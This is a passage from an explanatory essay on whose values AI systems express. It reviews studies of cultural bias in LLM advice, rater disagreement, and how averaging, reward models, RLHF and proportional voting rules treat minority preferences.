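Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, tested for individualism more directly, using GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model advised on ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, whether an eldest child should move abroad, and whether to question a doctor. The prompts represented users in ten countries. They were in English or a local language, and some named the user's country. Two other language models rated the 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted each country's World Values Survey benchmark, converted to the same scale, from the ratings.

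On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the benchmark. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. The gap was largest for questions about women's careers after marriage (1.85) and arranged marriage (about 1.8). The pattern reversed at work, where the models were slightly more deferential than the benchmark when a user asked about challenging a manager. It also reversed for Japan, where the models gave more group-oriented advice than Japanese survey answers would predict. If a developer responded by making advice to all Asian users more collectivist, that advice would rely on a stereotype instead of an individualist default.

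The direction of these results is easier to believe than their size. The survey has no questions about the dilemmas themselves, so the study uses people's acceptance of divorce as the benchmark for arranged marriage, and their attitude to authority as the benchmark for questioning a doctor. Nigeria has the study's largest gap, at 1.85, but its benchmark is so low that even a model that gave everyone identical advice would show a large gap there. The two rating models' scores were only moderately correlated (0.58). All three companies have since released newer models, which may give different advice.

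All three models gave more collectivist advice when the prompt named the user's country. This fits Zhang and colleagues' view that models have learned about other values but don't express them by default. But country is a crude signal of a user's values. Two users in Nigeria may belong to communities with very different expectations about marriage, and one of them may be asking because they disagree with their community.

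### Users' instructions and communities' norms

Developers' written rules also affect whose values a model follows. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec so that models could exercise judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The revised spec defines supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. It also adds a default that models follow relevant social norms, and guidance on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what people intend.

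A community's norms can affect the model even though the community isn't a party in this chain of command. The model can use those norms to interpret what a user wants, and a community's own organisation can act as a developer. For example, the minority's health council could build an assistant on an OpenAI model and instruct it to follow (c), patient and family together, within OpenAI's limits. A patient using a general-purpose assistant can ask for relatives to be included.

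The difficult case is a patient who would rather be alone when the community expects otherwise. Human agency is a reason to follow the patient's wish, while the default on social norms gives some weight to the family. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. He also considers the new version much like the old one in philosophy and practice. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully follow the new version, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), so how much the wording matters will depend on training.

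Respecting a user's choice is individualist in one sense, because a community's norm then has no authority over a member who rejects it. Many people would call that a protection. A model that respects users' choices can still give answers full of communal content, if users want them and the model can detect when they do.

### How raters, scales and disagreements change the result

Even when the candidate answers vary, the developer decides who rates them, on what scale, and how to handle disagreement. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested these decisions with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Participants rated answers to gender-related questions on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. To get a wide range of answers, the researchers instructed a model without safety filters to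 answer in different ways, for example as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. At least two people rated each answer, and they disagreed roughly 85% of the time.

Some of the disagreement was between social groups. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a statistical model of ordered ratings, so they probably describe differences in odds, not in average scores.

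The researchers then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity, on a 100-point scale, than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored about 5 points higher than those trained on Black participants'. But GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, so a higher score means only that an answer was closer to what GPT-4o-mini rates as emotionally aware. A model could match its group's own idea of emotional awareness and still score low.

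Agreement within the groups was also modest, ranging from 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A model trained on women's ratings learns an average of ratings from women who disagree with each other, just as the agents in the cooking game learned an average for Latino players.

Ratings on a five-point scale also reduced toxicity by about 22% more than the same ratings collapsed to "agree" or "disagree". The two-point version dropped the neutral ratings, so part of the difference may come from having less data. Losing the finer scale could be serious for a community, because someone who finds it slightly awkward to receive a diagnosis alone and someone who finds it a grave insult to their family would each count simply as "disagree".

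For disagreements, Ali and colleagues compared five treatments of the same toxicity ratings:

| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Use the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked about 53% better than using the majority rating. If three people rate an answer's toxicity as 1, 1 and 5, the majority rating is 1, and the person who found it highly toxic has no effect. The average is 2.3, which the researchers rounded to 2, so that person has some effect. Keeping all three ratings preserves the whole disagreement.

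Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. But averaging did nearly as well, even though, like majority voting, it reduces the ratings of each answer to one number. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from counting every rating, which doesn't require keeping dissenters' ratings separate. The study also measured toxicity, and a less toxic model doesn't necessarily follow the dissenters' values. It shows that majority voting can waste information that developers want, which is different from showing that it is unfair to a minority.

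### Choosing the voters and their weights

All these methods count people, but a developer could count communities instead. Under a "one community, one vote" rule, each community votes internally and then casts a single ballot. States also have one vote each in the United Nations General Assembly. In the health example, the majority and minority communities would have one ballot each. Because their rankings are exact opposites, every pair of policies would tie, and the Borda count would give each policy three points. The 30 would no longer lose, but the assistant would have no policy until somebody broke the tie.

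Intermediate weights give larger communities more votes, though less than in proportion to their size. The best-known proposal comes from the British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose, who argued in 1946 for weights based on the square root of a community's population. He wanted each person to have the same chance of affecting the final result, whatever the size of their community. If everyone else in a community of n people votes as if by tossing a coin, the chance that one person's vote decides the community's position is roughly

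√(2 / (πn))

A person's chance of being decisive within their community is about 9.5% in a community of 70 and 14.6% in a community of 30, which is about one and a half times as high. Weighting the communities by √70 and √30, or about 8.4 and 5.5, exactly offsets that advantage.

The argument for square-root weights assumes that a community's chance of deciding the final result is roughly proportional to its weight. This works best when there are many communities and none dominates. With only two, the larger one always wins. The coin-tossing assumption is a bigger problem here, because members of a community with a strong shared commitment don't vote independently. If all 30 members want the same thing, satisfying the most people means giving their delegate 30 votes. Square-root weights therefore make most sense for communities that are divided internally, which have the weakest claim to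 be represented by a single position.

A double majority requires a proposal to pass both a count of persons and a count of communities. Amendments to the Swiss constitution need a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. In November 2020, 50.7% of Swiss voters supported making companies liable for human rights abuses abroad, but the proposal failed because most cantons rejected it. The Council of the European Union needs the support of at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the population, to pass most of its laws. In 2007, Poland campaigned unsuccessfully for Council voting weights based on the square root of each state's population.

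With two communities, a majority of communities means both. The 70 could no longer impose (a), the patient alone, and the 30 could not impose (d), the family first. The existing policy would stay, so whoever chose it would have great power.

### Winning with a third of the people

Counting communities can also produce a result that most people oppose. Suppose the 100 people belong to five communities of 20, and they are deciding whether to replace (a) with (c), patient and family together. In three communities, 11 people support the change and 9 oppose it. In the other two, all 20 oppose it. The change wins by three communities to two, although 67 of the 100 people oppose it.

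| Community | For (c) | For (a) | Community's ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 9 | (c) |
| 2 | 11 | 9 | (c) |
| 3 | 11 | 9 | (c) |
| 4 | 0 | 20 | (a) |
| 5 | 0 | 20 | (a) |
| Total | 33 | 67 | (c) by 3 to 2 |

The change passes with 33 supporters and 67 opponents because it has a compound majority, meaning a majority of majorities. Bloc voting counts dissenters with their community's majority, so it counts 27 people who opposed (c) in its favor. Square-root weights would not change the result, because the communities are equal in size. A double majority rule would block the change, because it also requires a majority of persons.

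The share needed falls towards a quarter as communities become larger and more numerous, because it takes just over half the members of just over half the communities. With 101 communities of 101 members each, 2,601 of the 10,201 people are enough, or about 25.5%.

A developer could produce a compound majority without a formal vote by tidying up the labels before training. If the developer reduced each community's comparisons to its majority answer and trained a reward model on the five results, the formula for scores would give a gap of ln(3/2), or about 0.41, in favour of (c). Training on all 100 people's comparisons would instead give a gap of ln(67/33), or about 0.71, in favour of (a).

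Communities could report how their members are split instead of casting a single ballot. Three would report 55% support for (c) and two would report none, for an average of 33%. This removes the compound effect and can still give small communities extra weight where sizes differ. But communities would then no longer take positions as groups, which was part of the reason for counting communities.

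### Splitting and inventing communities

Once communities have votes, it matters who decides what counts as a community. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, divides the design of a collective choice into three decisions: who has standing, how to measure their values, and how to combine them. Society's combined values can't settle these decisions, because those values don't exist until somebody has made the decisions. Several answers to each may be ethically defensible, so designers can choose the one that gives the result they want.

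Gerrymandering, or drawing electoral boundaries for advantage, is Baum's main example of manipulating the third decision. If the 33 supporters of (c) were spread evenly across the five communities above, with six or seven in each, they would lose all five ballots. The result would change from 3–2 in favour to 5–0 against without anyone changing their opinion.

The boundaries of moral communities are even less settled than those of electoral districts. In the study of Swiss rail travellers, the researchers chose how many clusters to report, and the largest cluster was about seven times the size of the smallest. If each cluster had been given one vote, that choice would have affected how much voting power each traveller had.

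Communities can also divide themselves. Suppose the 30 people in the minority, who all want (d), register as three communities of ten, while the other 70 remain one community.

| Rule | 70 against one community of 30 | 70 against three communities of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 70 to 30 | 70 to 30 |
| Square-root weights | 8.4 to 5.5 | 8.4 to 9.5 |
| One community, one vote | 1 to 1 | 1 to 3 |
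| Double majority | neither side passes both counts | neither side passes both counts |

Under square-root weights, the split turns a loss into a win. Dividing a community into k equal parts multiplies its total weight by √k, or by k if every community gets one vote. The 70 would then have reason to split too. If all communities kept splitting until each had one member, the result would be one person, one vote.

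If weight depends only on size and smaller communities get more weight per member, splitting a community always increases its total weight. For splitting never to change the total, a community of 30 must have the same weight as 30 communities of one person, so weight must be proportional to the number of members.

Inventing a community can be easier still, especially online, where a few people can set up a forum in minutes. Counting people instead of communities is safer, but it can also be manipulated. Baum points out that if AI systems ever gain standing as voters, someone could copy the software many times and dominate the result. He also describes much worse methods, including killing or sterilising people who hold rival values. Such methods could work against any system that counts only the people alive when it measures values.

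Developers could make it harder to split or invent communities by fixing the list of communities before anyone knows which questions will come up, or by requiring a minimum size and a history of shared practice. An independent body could hear disputes over the list. But a young community, or a group of dissenters that has recently broken away, might have to wait years for recognition. Baum cautions that changing who counts isn't always wrong, since the campaign for women's suffrage also changed who counts. Telling good changes from bad ones requires an ethical standard that the voting system can't provide.

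### Whether communities should count as such

The strongest reason to give communities some weight of their own is historical. Baum observes that Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger part of the population of the Americas without genocide, and that they tend to value nonhuman life and future generations more than other populations do. A system that counts everyone alive today equally treats the results of that violence as a neutral starting point, which Baum compares to the principle that might makes right.

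But giving every community one vote would be a poor remedy, because it would help any small group, whether or not anyone had wronged it. A developer could instead give particular peoples additional weight and publish the reasons. That would require an argument about history, which people would dispute, but at least the argument would be public.

Another reason is that some commitments belong to a group and don't appear in a count of its members' preferences, such as a ruling that a council derives from agreed premises. If only individuals vote, the ruling isn't counted. This doesn't mean the council should have a vote, because a developer could instead show the ruling and its reasons to all voters, or ask members about their shared obligations rather than their personal tastes. People can vote for a policy because their community is committed to it, so counting individual votes is compatible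 with communal values.

The main argument against a separate community vote concerns its effect on the people inside the community. They will receive the diagnosis, and if they split 11 to 9, the nine would have their votes used for a policy they rejected. Also, someone who belongs to two communities would influence two ballots, while someone who belongs to none would influence no ballot.

Communities seem to have a better claim to shape the options than to vote on them. The minority's health council could write an answer in the style of (c), and developers could include it with the model's drafts whenever people compare answers about a serious diagnosis. The reward model would then learn how people rate a kind of answer that might otherwise never have appeared. But if all 100 people voted as before, (a) would still win by 70 to 30.

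## How averaging preferences outvotes a minority

When 100 people vote on a single policy, a group of 70 outvotes a group of 30. But an AI system may make thousands of decisions, and a fair method could let the minority win some of them. In practice, when preferences are averaged, a minority wins less than its share of the disputes, even though everybody's preferences affect the average. The minority does worst when the two groups disagree most.

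### One set of weights for 1.3 million people

The best-known case uses data from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people to build a system that could make such decisions. They described each outcome by 23 features, such as whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many of them are girls, doctors or dogs.

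The researchers estimated one weight per feature for each person. These weights give every outcome a score, as the weights on privacy and family involvement did for the health policies. The larger the gap between two outcomes' scores, the more likely that person is to choose the higher-scoring outcome. The researchers then averaged everyone's weights. In a new emergency, the car would score the possible outcomes with the average weights and choose the one with the highest score.

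Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the models for speed, because a car can't run 1.3 million models in a split second. In tests, the average weights picked the same outcome as the vote they replaced, a Borda count over the individual models, in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. They also prove that once the models are averaged, the highest-scoring option is a winner under the Borda count and most other common voting rules. The averaging therefore determines how a minority fares, and a developer can't repair the result by choosing a different voting rule afterwards.

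The individual models are rough because each person made only about 14 choices. The researchers expect much of this noise to cancel out across so many people. It probably does, but averaging also cancels out real differences in values.

### Why agreement depends on an angle

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, work out how often a minority gets the outcome it prefers under this method. They assume that there are two groups and that everyone in a group has the same weights. Each set of weights is a vector, or an arrow in a space with one dimension for each feature. Only the arrow's direction affects choices, because doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves the order unchanged, so all the arrows can have length 1.

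Suppose the majority's arrow points east and the minority's points north. The difference between any two options, x and y, is also an arrow, running from y to x. The majority prefers x if that arrow points into the eastern half of the compass, and the minority prefers x if it points into the northern half. So the groups disagree when it points into the north-west or south-east quarter. If all directions are equally likely, they disagree on half of all pairs, and groups whose arrows are φ degrees apart disagree on φ/180 of them.

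The same formula shows how often the average departs from each group. The average arrow lies between the other two, so it never overrules both groups at once, and whenever it departs from the majority's choice the minority has won. This gives

minority's share of disputes = (angle between average and majority) / (angle between minority and majority)

For a minority of 30%, put the majority's arrow at (1, 0) and the minority's at (cos φ, sin φ). Their weighted average is (0.7 + 0.3 cos φ, 0.3 sin φ), and its angle from the majority's arrow is

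arctan(0.3 sin φ / (0.7 + 0.3 cos φ))

When the minority's arrow is 90 degrees from the majority's, the average is (0.7, 0.3), which is 23.2 degrees from the majority's arrow, or about 26% of the way to the minority's. At 150 degrees, the average is (0.44, 0.15), which is 18.8 degrees from the majority's arrow, or about 12.5% of the way. At 180 degrees, the average is (0.4, 0), which points in the same direction as the majority's arrow.

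| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Average's angle from the majority | Disputes the 30% win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 8.9° | 30% |
| 60° | 33% | 17.0° | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 25.3° | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 12.5% |
| 180° | 100% | 0° | 0% |

When a minority's arrow points roughly the same way as the majority's, it turns the average a little towards itself. If it points the opposite way, it mostly shortens the average, which has no effect on choices. So the more often the two groups disagree, the smaller the share of disputes the minority wins.

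### Exaggerated reports

These figures are based on everyone reporting their preferences honestly. Feffer and colleagues then let each group report any weights it likes and look for an equilibrium, a pair of reports where neither group can gain by changing only its own. They consider pure strategies, in which each group picks one report instead of choosing at random. Whenever such an equilibrium exists, the majority wins every dispute.

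In the compass example, the 30% minority can turn the average by at most 25.4 degrees, the angle whose sine is 0.3/0.7, if the majority reports honestly. With the groups 90 degrees apart, exaggerating raises the share of disputes the minority wins only from 26% to 28%. The majority can respond by reporting an arrow 25.4 degrees south of east. If the minority then reports due north, the north and south components cancel and the average points due east, where the majority wants it. Neither group can then gain by changing its report.

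The majority can always change its report to make the average point in its true direction, because its 70% share outweighs any pull away from that direction by the other 30%. An outcome where the average points anywhere else is therefore not an equilibrium. A majority of 51% could do the same.

An equilibrium doesn't always exist. With a 30% minority, it requires the groups to be less than 154.6 degrees apart (180 minus 25.4). At wider angles, once the majority exaggerates to one side, the minority does better by pulling the average the other way. The majority then has to exaggerate to the other side, and the reports never settle.

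Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group can exaggerate their preferences without coordinating, provided they know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to exaggerate, since one answer among 18 million makes almost no difference. Exaggeration is a more realistic danger in small panels. Some of the Moral Machine researchers also worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, on a system that uses the preferences of a few dozen stakeholders to allocate donated food. In a panel that small, people may well know who disagrees with them.

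Taking the median of each weight would remove each person's incentive to exaggerate. But if 70 of the 100 reports are identical, the median is always the majority's weight, so the minority would lose every dispute even if everyone were honest. Using the preferences of one randomly chosen person would let the minority win 30% of disputes on average and give nobody a reason to lie. Economists have objected that this leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone who isn't chosen.

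### Dropping the simplifying assumptions

Members of any real group differ. Feffer and colleagues are right that this doesn't make the problems disappear, but it can make the effect larger or smaller. In the example with groups 90 degrees apart, if half of the minority's arrows point 45 degrees to one side of north and half 45 degrees to the other, their combined arrow is only 0.71 times as long. The 30 people then have the influence of 21, and the average turns 17 degrees instead of 23. If instead the majority is split this way and the minority is united, the average turns 31 degrees, more than a third of the way to the minority. A united minority can therefore have influence out of proportion to its size when the majority is divided.

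In the original method, arrows can also differ in length. A person whose choices follow their weights more consistently gets larger weights, and so has a longer arrow and more influence on the average.

The assumption that options differ equally often in every direction matters more. In the earlier description of the health example, the 70 gave privacy a weight of 0.8 and family involvement 0.2, and the 30 did the reverse. Those arrows are only 62 degrees apart, so the formula predicts that the minority will win about 28% of disputes. The average weights are 0.62 and 0.38, which give these totals:

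- (a) patient alone: 1.86
- (b) patient, with an offer to include family: 1.62
- (c) patient and family together: 1.38
- (d) family first: 1.14

This is the majority's order, and the minority loses all six comparisons. The formula fails because each step from (a) to (d) gives up a point of privacy and gains a point of family involvement, so the order depends only on which weight is larger. Any single set of weights would produce the majority's order, the minority's order or a four-way tie. An angle is therefore a poor guide to fairness unless the developer also knows which choices the system will face.

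### Reward models and the Borda count

Language model developers usually fit one reward model to pooled comparisons instead of estimating each person's weights, but the result is similar. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a reward model fitted in the standard way to comparisons from people with different values ranks answers by their Borda count.

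The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by total wins, which is how the Borda count ranks them.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any answer any score. Real training only approximates these conditions. For example, raters mostly see answers that a model tends to write, so the pairs are far from a uniform sample. A reward model is therefore best described as an approximate Borda count, but it still has the Borda count's known weaknesses, including the incentive to misreport preferences.

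The Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel about each option, beyond where they rank it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly improves its answers for most users and badly hurts those who need the money. Suppose that mentioning the grant takes 1 point of benefit from each of 80 students and gives 10 points to each of the other 20. The net benefit is 200 − 80 = 120 points, but mentioning the grant loses by 80 votes to 20.

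The same could happen with a diagnosis, if the majority finds an offer to include relatives mildly awkward and the minority finds its absence deeply hurtful. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always identify from comparisons alone which answer has the greatest average benefit, even with unlimited data. A reward model ranks answers correctly by average benefit when people's valuations vary in the same random way for every answer. Careless mistakes fit that condition reasonably well, but moral disagreements about particular answers fit it poorly. The researchers also caution that giving extreme preferences more weight could be dangerous, since some people who hold them want bad things.

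They suggest having the reward model return a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where there is hidden disagreement. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers' content explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness ratings, 77% when it was trained on the harmlessness ratings, and only 53% when it was trained on both. A developer could use the same measure to discover that two communities' ratings conflict, even without knowing who gave which rating, but would still have to decide what to do about the disagreement.

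### From a narrow lead to near-uniform behaviour

A language model could in principle respond to a 70–30 split by giving one answer 70% of the time and the other 30%. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show why standard RLHF produces something much more lopsided. If a share p of people prefer one of two answers, the fully trained model gives that answer with a probability proportional to

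(probability under the starting model) × p^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Researchers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises people's preferences to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power.

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to follow (a) or (b). With β at 0.1, the 70–30 split becomes (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1, so the assistant follows (a) 99.98% of the time. Even a 51–49 split becomes roughly 60–40, and with β at 0.01 it becomes 98–2. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without a penalty, the model would always give the answer with the highest score.

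The starting model can also exclude a minority's values. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that if the starting model gives an answer a probability of practically zero, training leaves it there, whatever people prefer. This puts communities whose values rarely appear in models' default answers at a disadvantage.

Matching the split exactly isn't obviously fair either, because a patient from the minority would still get (a) 70% of the time, and some patients from the majority would get (b) by chance. Exaggerating the majority's lead can also be useful when people disagree because of mistakes. If 30 of 100 people misread an answer, a developer should want the model to follow the other 70. In the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed about 37% of the time, and researchers think much of that disagreement is random error.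 Slocum and colleagues propose a training method with a separate setting for variety that can reproduce the population's split. In their experiments, the method worked best between standard training and an exact match, because too much variety lowered the quality of the answers.

### When averaging does little harm

Averaging works well when people broadly agree. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the Moral Machine data, 404 people's choices between kidney patients, and the choices of 19 stakeholders at 412 Food Rescue. They compared five rules, including averaging, the Borda count and the angular mean, which is designed to be proportional. All five did almost equally well. The average weights were never more than about 1.2 degrees from the angular mean. That gap would change fewer than one comparison in 100 if the differences between options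 were equally likely to point in any direction.

The rules coincided because people's weights were similar. The average angle between two sets of weights was 21 degrees in the Moral Machine data, 57 degrees in the kidney data and 62 degrees in the food data. Baharav and colleagues also simulated two opposing groups and found that the choice of rule made little difference at angles of up to 90 degrees. At 90 degrees, a minority of 30% wins only 26% of disputes, but it agrees with the majority on about half of all pairs, so it gets the result it wants about 63% of the time.

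These results are reassuring about the choice of rule, but less so about minorities. The "voters" in the Moral Machine data were 137 countries, because the researchers pooled all the responses from each country before fitting its weights. The comparison therefore couldn't show how minorities within a country fared. The standard was also easy to meet. In the kidney data, each person counted as a separate group, entitled to agree with only 1/404 of the comparisons. The worst-served person agreed with about a third of them, which is far above the standard but worse than chance. The test didn't measure whether a cohesive 30% of the participants would get 30% of what they wanted.

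Broad agreement can also hide sharp disagreement about particular features. Averaging did far worse when Baharav and colleagues kept only the two features that divided people most, which in the kidney data were past alcoholism and a criminal record. The worst-served person then agreed with the averaged preferences on fewer than one comparison in 1,000. This was a deliberately hard test, since real patients differ in many other ways, but some real decisions do depend on one or two contested features.

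The health assistant could easily be such a case. Both communities presumably want accurate, clear and kind answers, so across all medical questions their weights might be only a few degrees apart, and averaging would serve both well. They would still be opposed on who should hear a serious diagnosis first. A developer who measured disagreement across all the assistant's answers would probably conclude that averaging was safe, and would find the conflict only by measuring serious diagnoses separately.

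## Rules that give each group a proportional share or protect the worst-off group

Under averaging, a minority wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, and the gap is widest where the groups disagree most. Proportional rules try to correct this. For example, they give a group that makes up 30% of the population at least 30% of the influence over outcomes. Egalitarian rules ignore population shares and favour whichever group is worst off.

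Testing whether a rule is proportional requires a measure of each group's influence. This could be the share of all pairs of options that the system ranks as the group would, the share of separate decisions that match the group's preference, or the probability that a chatbot gives the group's favourite answer. A rule can be proportional by one of these measures and still give a group no influence by another.

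### Averaging directions

When two groups' arrows point in nearly opposite directions, the ordinary average mostly cancels the smaller one out. Baharav and colleagues avoid this by averaging the directions themselves. Their angular mean is the direction θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ αᵢ × (angle between θ and θᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is the arrow of group i, and αᵢ is the group's share of the population. Replacing the angles with straight-line distances would give the ordinary average.

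With two groups, the angular mean divides the arc between their arrows in proportion to population. If a 70% majority and a 30% minority are 150 degrees apart, the angular mean lies 0.3 × 150 = 45 degrees from the majority and 105 degrees from the minority. The ordinary average lies 18.8 degrees from the majority and 131.2 degrees from the minority.

If options differ equally often in every direction, two arrows 105 degrees apart give opposite rankings for 105/180 of all pairs of options. The minority therefore agrees with the angular mean on about 42% of pairs, and with the ordinary average on about 27%.

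Baharav and colleagues prove that the angular mean lies within (1 − αᵢ) × 180 degrees of group i's arrow, however many groups there are. For a group of 30%, the limit is 126 degrees, which guarantees that the mean agrees with the group on at least 30% of pairs. They show that if the mean were beyond the limit, a direction on the other side of the group's arrow would have a smaller sum, which contradicts the definition of the mean.

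The 42% is much higher than the share of disputes the minority wins, because it includes pairs on which the two groups agree. At 150 degrees, they agree on a sixth of all pairs (about 17%), and any reasonable rule will rank those as both groups want. Under the angular mean, the minority also wins 30% of the disputed pairs, which adds 25 percentage points. Under the ordinary average, it wins only 12.5% of them, which adds about 10.

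The guarantee can be easy to meet because it covers all pairs, including those on which the groups already agree. The ordinary average also agrees with this minority on at least 30% of pairs until the groups are about 146 degrees apart, even though it sides with the minority on less than 30% of disputed pairs at every angle. A developer who reports that every group gets its share may mostly be measuring how much the groups already agreed.

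The guarantee is also weaker for a community whose members differ slightly, because it applies to people with identical weights. If each of the 30 has slightly different weights, each counts as a group of 1% and is guaranteed only 1% of pairs.

Exaggeration is a bigger problem with the angular mean than with the ordinary average. Suppose the groups are 90 degrees apart and the majority reports honestly. If the minority reports an arrow 170 degrees from the majority's, the angular mean moves from 27 degrees to 51, and the minority's share of disputes rises from 30% to 57%. Under the ordinary average, the same minority could gain only about two percentage points by exaggerating.

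### Why fixed weights can't be fair every time

The angular mean is proportional only in the long run. Baharav and colleagues also measure how the worst-served group fares in each batch when a system ranks options in batches. They prove that for any batch size of three or more, there are populations for which no fixed set of weights gives that group its full share on average. This is because when a batch's options lie almost on a line, a fixed set of weights tends to reproduce one group's order or its reverse.

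The four health policies are such a batch. The angular mean of the two communities' weights still gives privacy more weight, so the minority loses all six comparisons, as it did under averaging. In larger batches, the possible shortfall shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of options.

Proportional Sequential Borda, which Patrick Lederer introduced in 2025, can do better than a rule with fixed weights. It puts the Borda winner first, reduces each group's weight according to how much the group contributed to the winner's score, and repeats the process for the next place. In every batch, the ranking is guaranteed to agree with each group on at least its proportional share of the comparisons, rounded down. In the health example, 30% of six comparisons is 1.8, so the ranking must agree with the minority on at least one. But the Borda winner, (a), still comes first, so an assistant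 that follows only the top policy would never act on the comparison the minority won.

In the tests on real data, the choice of rule mattered mainly when Baharav and colleagues kept only the two most divisive features. For those tests, the table shows how much the worst-served voter agreed with the result over many batches of ten options, as a multiple of that voter's entitlement.

| Data | Ordinary average | Borda count | Angular mean | Proportional Sequential Borda |
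|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food donations (19 people) | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Kidney patients (404 people) | 0.3 | 11 | 3.3 | 76 |
| Moral Machine (137 countries) | 0.4 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 30 |

The angular mean met the standard in all three datasets, but its score of 3.3 in the kidney data means the worst-served person agreed with less than 1% of the comparisons. Under Proportional Sequential Borda, the figure was about 19%. The ordinary Borda count beat the angular mean in two datasets, but when the researchers selected small samples of voters in sharply separated clusters, it often fell below the standard while the angular mean stayed well above it.

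### Carrying influence over from lost decisions

A system can also keep track of which voters got their way in earlier decisions. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) studies a series of decisions in which each voter approves one or more options. The paper's basic standard is that if 30% of voters agree on every decision, they should approve of at least 30% of the outcomes. A stronger version also covers groups that agree only some of the time. Under that version, 30% of voters who agreed on half of the decisions would be entitled to 15% of the outcomes.

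These standards apply to any set of voters who happen to agree, so nobody has to list the communities in advance. A community can't gain influence by registering as three separate communities, because only individual voters count toward a group's share.

Suppose the developers of the health assistant have ten policy questions to settle, such as who may see test results and whom to call after a fall, and the two communities disagree about all of them. Majority rule would decide all ten in the majority's favor. Sequential Phragmén, which adapts a method proposed in 1894 for electing the Swedish parliament, assigns each decision a fixed number of points and divides them equally among the people who approve it. If the number is 210, each supporter gets 3 points when the group of 70 wins and 7 points when the group of 30 wins. For each question, the rule picks the option whose supporters would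 each have the lower running total after the new points are added.

| Decision | Majority members' total if they win | Minority members' total if they win | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | Majority |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | Majority |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | Minority |
| 4 | 9 | 14 | Majority |
| 5 | 12 | 14 | Majority |
| 6 | 15 | 14 | Minority |

After ten decisions the majority has won seven and the minority three.

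The Method of Equal Shares instead gives everyone an equal budget at the start, which requires knowing the number of decisions in advance. With ten decisions, each of the 100 people gets 1 unit, and each decision costs 10. Each decision goes to the option that costs each of its supporters least. The 70 therefore spend their whole budget on the first seven decisions, each person paying 1/7 of a unit per decision, and the 30 buy the last three, each paying 1/3.

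That order can hurt a minority. Chandak and colleagues describe a case with the same numbers where the 30 agree on the first seven decisions but each want something different on the last three. Once the majority has spent its budget, the minority can't pay for any option because too few of its members support the same one. The usual methods for settling the remaining decisions choose the majority's options again, so the 30 get nothing, although the stronger standard entitles them to two decisions.

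Proportional Approval Voting considers all the decisions together. The first chosen outcome that a voter approves is worth 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on, and the rule picks the combination with the most points. In the example it also gives the majority seven decisions and the minority three. Moving one decision to either group would lower the total, since an eighth for the majority would add 70/8 = 8.75 points but lose 30/3 = 10 from the minority, and a fourth for the minority would add 30/4 = 7.5 but lose 70/7 = 10 from the majority.

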